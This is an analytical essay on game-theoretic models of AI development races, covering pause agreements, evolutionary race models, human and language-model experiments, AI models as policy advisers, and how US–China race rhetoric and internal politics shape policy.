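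In Gan's game, such curbs could help or harm a future agreement. They slow the follower's research, which gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. But they may convince the follower that it would do worse in a race and therefore deserves less from a deal. If the follower's expected share of control fell from 50% to 45%, both in a race and under the agreement, it would gain less from pausing and be more tempted to cheat. The response window needed would rise from 6.9 months to 8.9. The pause could then hold only until month 10.8, unless the curbs lengthened the actual window enough to compensate.

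## Experiments with people and language models playing AI races

Most of the models discussed so far assume that each player works out its best response to its rivals. Companies and governments may instead copy whatever has worked for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between players who do this. People and language models have since played versions of that race, so the model can be compared with actual choices, which is rare for models of the AI race.

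### A race in which developers copy success

Two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. In every round, each chooses safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs 1 per round, while unsafe development is free and 1.5 times as fast. The two share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie. A developer that is always unsafe has a chance $p$ of a disaster that wipes out its earnings, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that chance.

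The developers belong to a population of 100, and each follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then repeating the rival's last move. Now and then, a developer earning $f_B$ looks at another earning $f_A$ and copies its strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_A-f_B)}}.$$

When $\beta$ is zero, a developer copies another with probability one half regardless of earnings, and when $\beta$ is large, developers nearly always copy the better earner. In this model, which comes from evolutionary game theory, developers don't need to understand the game. Unsafe development spreads if the developers who use it earn more.

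In a short race, the prize dwarfs the market. Han and colleagues measure earnings per round, so finishing early counts as a gain. If $s$ is the speed of unsafe development, two safe developers earn in proportion to $1/2$ each and two unsafe ones to $s(1-p)/2$. Developers are therefore better off if all are safe when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so it earns $s(1-p)$ and its rival nothing. Safety spreads more easily than unsafe development only if it earns more against an even mix of the two, which requires

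$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

With $s$ at 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Risk if always unsafe ($p$) | Better for developers | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little |

In a long race, the prize is so remote that market earnings matter more. If nobody checks for unsafe development, two safe developers each earn 1 per round and two unsafe ones each earn $2(1-p)$, so they earn more by being safe only when $p$ is above 50%. Yet conditional safety has the advantage over unsafe development when $p$ is above about 25%. When $p$ is between about 25% and 50%, developers therefore settle on safety although they would earn more by taking risks, and Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in that range.

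That advice is questionable for two reasons. "Social welfare" in this model is the developers' average payoff, so it leaves out harm to the public. The model also makes conditional safety look better than it should, because a developer that copies an unsafe rival earns about as much as the rival but bears no disaster risk.

Safety is harder to sustain in a short race with more competitors, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. It also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), each developer competes only with its neighbours in a network. Arranging the network as a regular grid changed almost nothing, but unsafe development fell markedly when a few developers had many more connections than the rest. Regulators might then need to influence only those few.

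### People racing for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the short race into an online game. Each participant ran a company and raced one other participant. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

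Each player earned 1 point per round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who got further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the points.

Only a player who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback, which erased everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in six of nine rounds would face a 40% chance of losing everything.

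The next table gives a player's average points if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones, so there is no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other. But players can change course during the race. A player who is unsafe once and then copies an always-safe rival stays half a step ahead and wins. In a nine-round race, this strategy earns about 99 points on average, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

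If players strongly tend to copy whoever earns more, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe play 99% of the time at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. From the second round on, people actually played unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time, which is much less than predicted at the two lower risks and much more at the highest.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at a 90% risk level than at 60%, but the data did not support it. Players' risk appetite, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. They added the 10% group later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their original predictions. Unsafe play was about 8 percentage points higher in that group, but 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The effect of the risk level was no longer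 statistically significant once they controlled for nationality and other variables.

The evolutionary model fits these results only if copying is very noisy. At the best-fitting $\beta$ of 0.01, a player would copy someone who earned 50 points more with a probability of just 62%. This is weak support for the idea that successful strategies spread by copying, and the experiment couldn't test that idea directly because each participant played one race and saw only one rival.

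The rival's previous move mattered more than the size of the risk. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This comes from an exploratory analysis, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that it is only an association, since each choice also depends on everything earlier in the race.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest regression, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just been safe, and the result barely reached statistical significance. In a simpler regression, the estimated effect was weak and in the opposite direction. The effect of a lead is hard to interpret because players get ahead by making unsafe choices.

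### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven language models play this game, each against copies of itself. Their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), reports unsafe play by five of the models at every risk level.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
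| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

*The figures for people leave out the first round.*

The two OpenAI models barely responded to the risk. The three Gemini models played more safely as it rose, but at 90% risk none came near the predicted collapse in unsafe play.

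The other two models were safer overall. Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe 22% of the time over the first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5 was unsafe 33% of the time. Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest, so its overall rate implies that it was also rarely unsafe when the risk was 60%. This pattern is the most profitable one in the payoff table above for two players who always match each other, so it is a sensible way to play against a copy of oneself. It doesn't show how Opus 5 would treat a rival that raced.

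GPT-5.4 nano's averages in the table are close to those for people, but similar averages can come from different behaviour. In a statistical model of each group's choices, the rival's last move had 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano.

People also varied much more than most of the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People followed all eleven, while Opus 5 followed only two and 95% of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three. A classifier given five rounds of play correctly identified Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 97% of the time but people only 33%, because different people resembled different models.

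Some of that difference comes from the comparison itself, because the human sample was 340 different people, while each model's sample was 60 records of play from the same system under the same instructions. The seven models differed greatly from one another, so a race among different models could be quite varied. But if every company relied on the same model, an error in its judgement could affect all of them at once.

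Pham and colleagues told some models to act as executives with different attitudes to risk. The most risk-loving description raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points compared with the most cautious one, depending on the model. A company could therefore get very different decisions from the same AI by changing one sentence about risk in its instructions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues' main comprehension audit covered a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model was right 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. The human players had to pass a comprehension test before playing.

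Adding companies had no steady effect on the two models that Pham and colleagues tested in larger races.

| Companies | GPT-5 nano, unsafe play | GPT-5.4 nano, unsafe play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

These numbers are weak evidence about competition itself, because the market doesn't grow when companies join. Three safe companies earn about 0.33 each per round, four earn nothing and five lose 0.2 each, so adding companies also makes safe development less profitable.

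### When governments and labs ask AI for advice

A government is more likely to consult a language model than to let it make the decisions in an AI race. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models as advisers in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 two-party dilemmas, including prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games of chicken. In one, two competing companies must each decide whether to delay a power-grid management system until its alignment work is finished.

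Cobben and colleagues had each model advise both sides separately, then counted how often the two recommendations together produced the highest total payoff. Across fifteen models, that happened in 61% of cases.

| Adviser | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 79% |
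| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all fifteen | 47% | 57% | 77% |

A model that scores low in a prisoner's dilemma isn't necessarily giving its client bad advice, because the client does better by racing whatever the rival does. The stag hunt results are more worrying because several models usually failed to reach mutual restraint, even though it is an equilibrium in those games and the best outcome for both sides.

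The choice of adviser could affect the race. When a defence minister had to choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration. If one minister followed Claude's advice and a rival followed Grok's, the first would get the worst outcome in the scenario. A government that expected this might prefer a more aggressive adviser. If both ministers followed Claude's advice, both would limit their weapons, but neither could be sure which model the other had consulted.

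The models' advice also depended on how the question was put. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the advice more self-interested on average, and the share of prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken that ended in the best joint outcome fell by about 11 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual racing, 91% of the time. An analyst who reduces a crisis to a payoff table may get more hawkish advice than one who describes what is at stake.

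Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve the outcomes. When the prompt said that a respected mediator had recommended the cooperative action, the rate of best joint outcomes across six models rose from 62% to 93%, but this test partly measured whether models do as they are told. Promises sometimes backfired. In games of chicken, models often responded to them by going straight ahead. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% when each side heard that the other intended to yield, and to 38% when a contract bound the other side to do so.

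Advisers may also change quickly. Providers withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before Cobben and colleagues could retest them.

### From online players to states and companies

The human players were online workers, with an average age of 28, who earned £2 for about 20 minutes plus a bonus of up to £5. They decided alone and had two minutes for each choice, whereas a head of government has advisers, months to think and far more to lose. Higher stakes might make people more careful or more determined to win, and an experiment with only one size of prize can't show which.

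The rules of the game make it harder to generalise to AI labs than the size of the prize does. A player who lost the race was safe from the setback, however reckless the winner had been. In the evolutionary model, this is a large part of why unsafe play collapses at a 90% risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays unsafe, a conditionally safe player stays half a step behind and keeps about 17 points, while a player who matched the rival throughout would average 7. Losing the race would not protect a lab from an AI catastrophe that harms everyone, so the rates of unsafe play in this game cannot be used to estimate how often labs would cut corners.

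Players also saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas labs can hide their best models for months. Researchers have often failed to find reactions to rivals in countries' military budgets. The experiment makes it plausible that people respond to a rival's recklessness when they can see it, but it gives no estimate of how strongly a government would respond to a rumour of it.

It also does not show that competition made anyone less safe. Every participant had a rival and the same incentive to win, and only the maximum risk differed between groups. No group developed the technology alone, so we can't tell how many of the unsafe choices were due to the race and how many to the higher pay for being unsafe in each round.

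## Which assumptions decide what the models say

In the online race, the setback did not affect the loser. Changing that rule would change who has a reason to be careful. Models of the AI race often give different results because of a single rule like this.

| Question | Yes, if | No, if |
|---|---|---|
| Do more competitors add danger? | They split a fixed pool of resources, or each builds a dangerous AI of its own | Capability decides the race and only weak competitors cut corners |
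| Does it help to know a rival's progress? | Players can respond to what they learn | Players choose once and find that they are almost level |
| Does greater danger slow a race? | Holding back makes a player safer | The danger is the same whether or not a player holds back |

In Gan's baseline, five labs race harder than three because each counts a smaller share of a fixed total danger. If each lab instead adds its own danger, delay protects a lab equally well however many rivals it has. Under Gan's payoff formula, finishing a month sooner is then worth 2.75% to each of three labs and 2.5% to each of five, because the prize is harder to win against four rivals than against two. Five labs therefore race slightly less hard than three, but the total risk is still higher because more AI systems could fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable firm creates danger, so a third firm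 level with the other two would add none directly.

Among the models of disclosure, Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose their level of safety only once, while Fudenberg and Koh let firms keep adjusting their speed. Requiring labs to publish their capabilities could therefore worsen a close race today and still be essential to an agreement to slow down.

The models differ in how much a player reduces the danger by holding back. In Tan's example, deploying first is worth −50 and coming second is worth −120, and the chance of ruin is 20% either way. If holding back lowered that chance to 8%, a country would do better to come second. If ruin were twice as bad, lowering the chance to 14% would be enough.

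### When the danger ends

In Gan's agreement model, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period. If the danger lasts until both countries have finished, the chance is 79%, even though the countries behave identically in both cases.

At the end of the pause, each country has 16 times as much compute as at the start, which makes research four times as fast at any given capability. The leader finishes about six and a half months later, in month 30.5. The follower has then covered less than a fifth of the capability scale and needs another eight months. Working through Gan's equations gives this breakdown of the hazard:

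| Source of danger | Total hazard |
|---|---|
| Leader's AI, until the leader finishes | 0.04 |
| Follower's AI, until the leader finishes | 0.03 |
| Follower's AI, during the next eight months | 1.5 |

If the danger ends when the leader arrives, the total is 0.07 and the probability is $1 - e^{-0.07}$, or 7%. Counting the last eight months raises the total to about 1.57 and the probability to 79%.

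Those months are so dangerous because the pause does little for the follower's safety. The leader moves its research compute into safety during the pause, while the follower learns at half the leader's normal rate. When the follower enters the upper half of the capability scale, around month 34, it has the equivalent of 17 months of safety research at the leader's normal rate, compared with 15 for a lab that reaches that level without ever pausing.

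The result also depends on the assumption that the follower neglects safety. If the follower matched the leader's safety research during the pause, the same equations would give a risk below 10%, even if the danger lasted until both countries had finished.

Neither ending is very convincing. The lower figure depends on the assumption that the winner can end the danger from its rival's AI. The prospect of that much power over a rival would make both countries want to race. The higher figure requires a country whose AI surpasses human scientists in every domain to spend eight months doing nothing about its rival's dangerous programme.

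The choice of ending also reverses the ranking of policies that the leader could adopt alone while the follower races.

| Leader's policy | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Compute floors, 5% for capability research | 41% | 86% |
| Compute floors, 0.85% for capability research | 67% | 67% |

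The 12-month pause ranks first among these policies in one column but last among the three restraints in the other. When 0.85% goes to capability research, the two countries finish almost together in month 47, so the choice of ending makes no difference. Because the leader is so slow, the follower also has less to copy and therefore more time to learn about safety.

### What a lead is worth

If the follower breaks the agreement on the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the leader after 12 months. It then has nothing left to copy and must rely on its own research, which is much slower. The leader restarts with 64 times its original compute and finishes in month 39.6, before the follower.

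If only finishing first mattered, this breakout would gain the follower nothing, and the leader would need no monitoring to deter it. But in the agreement game, a successful breakout is worth 3.2 and a mutual pause is worth 2.5. Gan justifies this by assuming that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it before either country finishes.

For two countries with equal capability and compute, overtaking is immediate, so Gan has to specify how large a lead is decisive. At the baseline cost of monitoring, that choice determines how long a pause can hold:

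| Decisive lead, in months of full-speed progress | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| 6 | Never |
| 9 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12.4 |
| 18 (the whole takeoff period) | 22.8 |

Nobody can pick the right row without knowing what a country could do with an AI that far ahead.

### Is there a finish line?

In an interview for *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman says that the race has no finish line and that being first matters only in some areas. He compares better models to faster cars, where the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers and almost nobody else. Cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research may need the very best model, but most users could manage with a much weaker one.

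Furman also doubts that one company will take most of the market, although the labs' valuations and spending suggest they are aiming for this. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but a ChatGPT user loses nothing if a friend uses Claude, and switching between the two is fairly easy. Similarly, he expects the US and China to keep copying each other's discoveries.

If Furman is right, several models exaggerate the pressure to race. In the RAND example, building AGI first was worth 100 and building it second was worth 20, so a country that accelerated alone gained 16 before counting the danger. If second place were worth 60, the gain would be 8. That is less than the assumed danger of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

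But Furman makes an exception for national security, where he says the second best "just may not work". His argument therefore applies much better to labs competing for customers than to governments.

People who expect a decisive advantage think this exception could outweigh everything else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the argument that, if AI rapidly improved itself, one country could pull far ahead before its rivals reacted. It might then neutralise their nuclear weapons by locating their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. Others expect espionage to erode any lead quickly.

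Bauschard quotes Amodei's warning that AI-driven drones could let China dominate democracies militarily, and objects that drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and military units to operate them. This is a strong objection to treating a software lead of several months as a military victory, because factories take years to build. It is weaker when applied to cyberattacks, which a country could launch as soon as its model was good enough.

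A false belief in a decisive advantage could still be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis even if no such strike could succeed. A model that predicts whether governments will race should therefore use the prize they believe in, but whether they ought to race depends on the actual prize.

### Who decides for a country?

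Most of the models give each country one set of payoffs, but American officials disagree about what winning means. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a military victory, which calls for guarding the best systems closely, from an economic one, where the race is more like one to secure oil than one to build nuclear weapons.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how two views of winning have shaped US policy. Biden administration officials restricted China's access to chips because they feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". Selling a chip to China is a loss under the first view but can be a gain under the second, so a single payoff can't represent both.

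The resulting policy is inconsistent. The cover of Trump's 2025 AI plan read "Winning the Race", but Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that national security experts were angry that his administration had resumed sales of some Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026, CNA reported new American curbs on AI chips just as Trump and Xi were displaying goodwill.

A government can behave like this even if everyone in it is consistent. Suppose three equally powerful groups rank a deal with China, tighter chip curbs and freer chip sales:

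| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials who fear losing control of AI | Deal | Curbs | Sales |
| Security officials who fear China | Curbs | Sales | Deal |
| Officials close to the chip industry | Sales | Deal | Curbs |

Two of the three groups prefer a deal to curbs, two prefer curbs to sales, and two prefer sales to a deal. A majority therefore prefers some other option to whichever one the government chooses, so the policy may depend on which options come up for decision and when.

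Companies try to influence that decision. Transformer reports that a campaign group backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda. Nvidia gains from chip sales and Anthropic from weaker Chinese competitors. The apparent national interest may therefore partly reflect who lobbied most effectively.

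Views on AGI also differ within China. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build it, but the government has not pooled the country's compute, which according to Transformer is necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI at scale.

Divisions like these matter most when a model relies on a threat. If the leader's agencies spent two months arguing over evidence of cheating before they restarted its programme, the pause in Gan's model could hold only until month 10.9 instead of 18.9. Divisions affect the catch-up formula less, because it describes how fast a follower advances rather than how a government decides.

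### Can talk of a race create one?

American leaders describe AI as a race far more openly than Chinese leaders do. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Straits Times reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Companies have used the same language to ask for money. According to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. The AI Now Institute calls the AI arms race framing a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

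China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.

This evidence makes it doubtful that China is openly racing to superintelligence, but it does not rule out a quieter effort. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public. They and Transformer both rely on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

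*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how talk of an AI race could create one. People use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips whose specifications had been reduced to comply with American export rules. American officials took the model's success as a sign that the controls leaked and needed tightening. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said the controls had failed and would only push Chinese firms to innovate on their own.

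Liu and Widder also looked at what the public said about those chips. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price, while engineers on the Chinese platform Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

Whether talk of a race can cause one depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries race whatever they hear. In the first stag hunt example, a country holds back only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will too. Talk that lowered its confidence from 85% to 75% would make it race, and its rival would then have good reason to race too. Anyone who calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy is therefore assuming that the countries would hold back if they trusted each other, or that the talk itself makes losing seem worse.

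The evidence for a causal effect is thin. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence technology firms were warning about China. But ChatGPT came out during that period, so the request might have grown anyway. Transformer also reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the opening line of Trump's AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests how one country's rhetoric could weaken the people in the other who are most open to an agreement.

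### Using the models without misreading them

The models are most useful for finding out which facts matter. For the 24-month pause, the follower's safety research matters more than the visible gap in capability. That gives negotiators a reason to ask for safety commitments as well as a halt.

The models also reveal premises that people leave unstated. Someone who says that a pause would make AI safe has to explain what happens to the second country's programme after the first country's has finished. Someone who says that a six-month lead would be decisive should accept that two equal rivals could not sustain a pause at Gan's baseline cost of monitoring.

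Comparisons between policies are useful if they give the same result when a doubtful assumption changes. The comparison between the 12-month pause and the 5% compute floors does not, because the better policy depends on when the danger ends. But under both assumptions about when the danger ends, the floors beat full speed and improving the follower's safety lowers the risk.

Gan says that the baseline numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk. With the 24-month mutual pause, the modelled risk is 7% in the baseline, 26% if the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, and 79% if the danger continues until both countries finish. Averaging the three would not produce a forecast, because nobody has established how likely each set of assumptions is.
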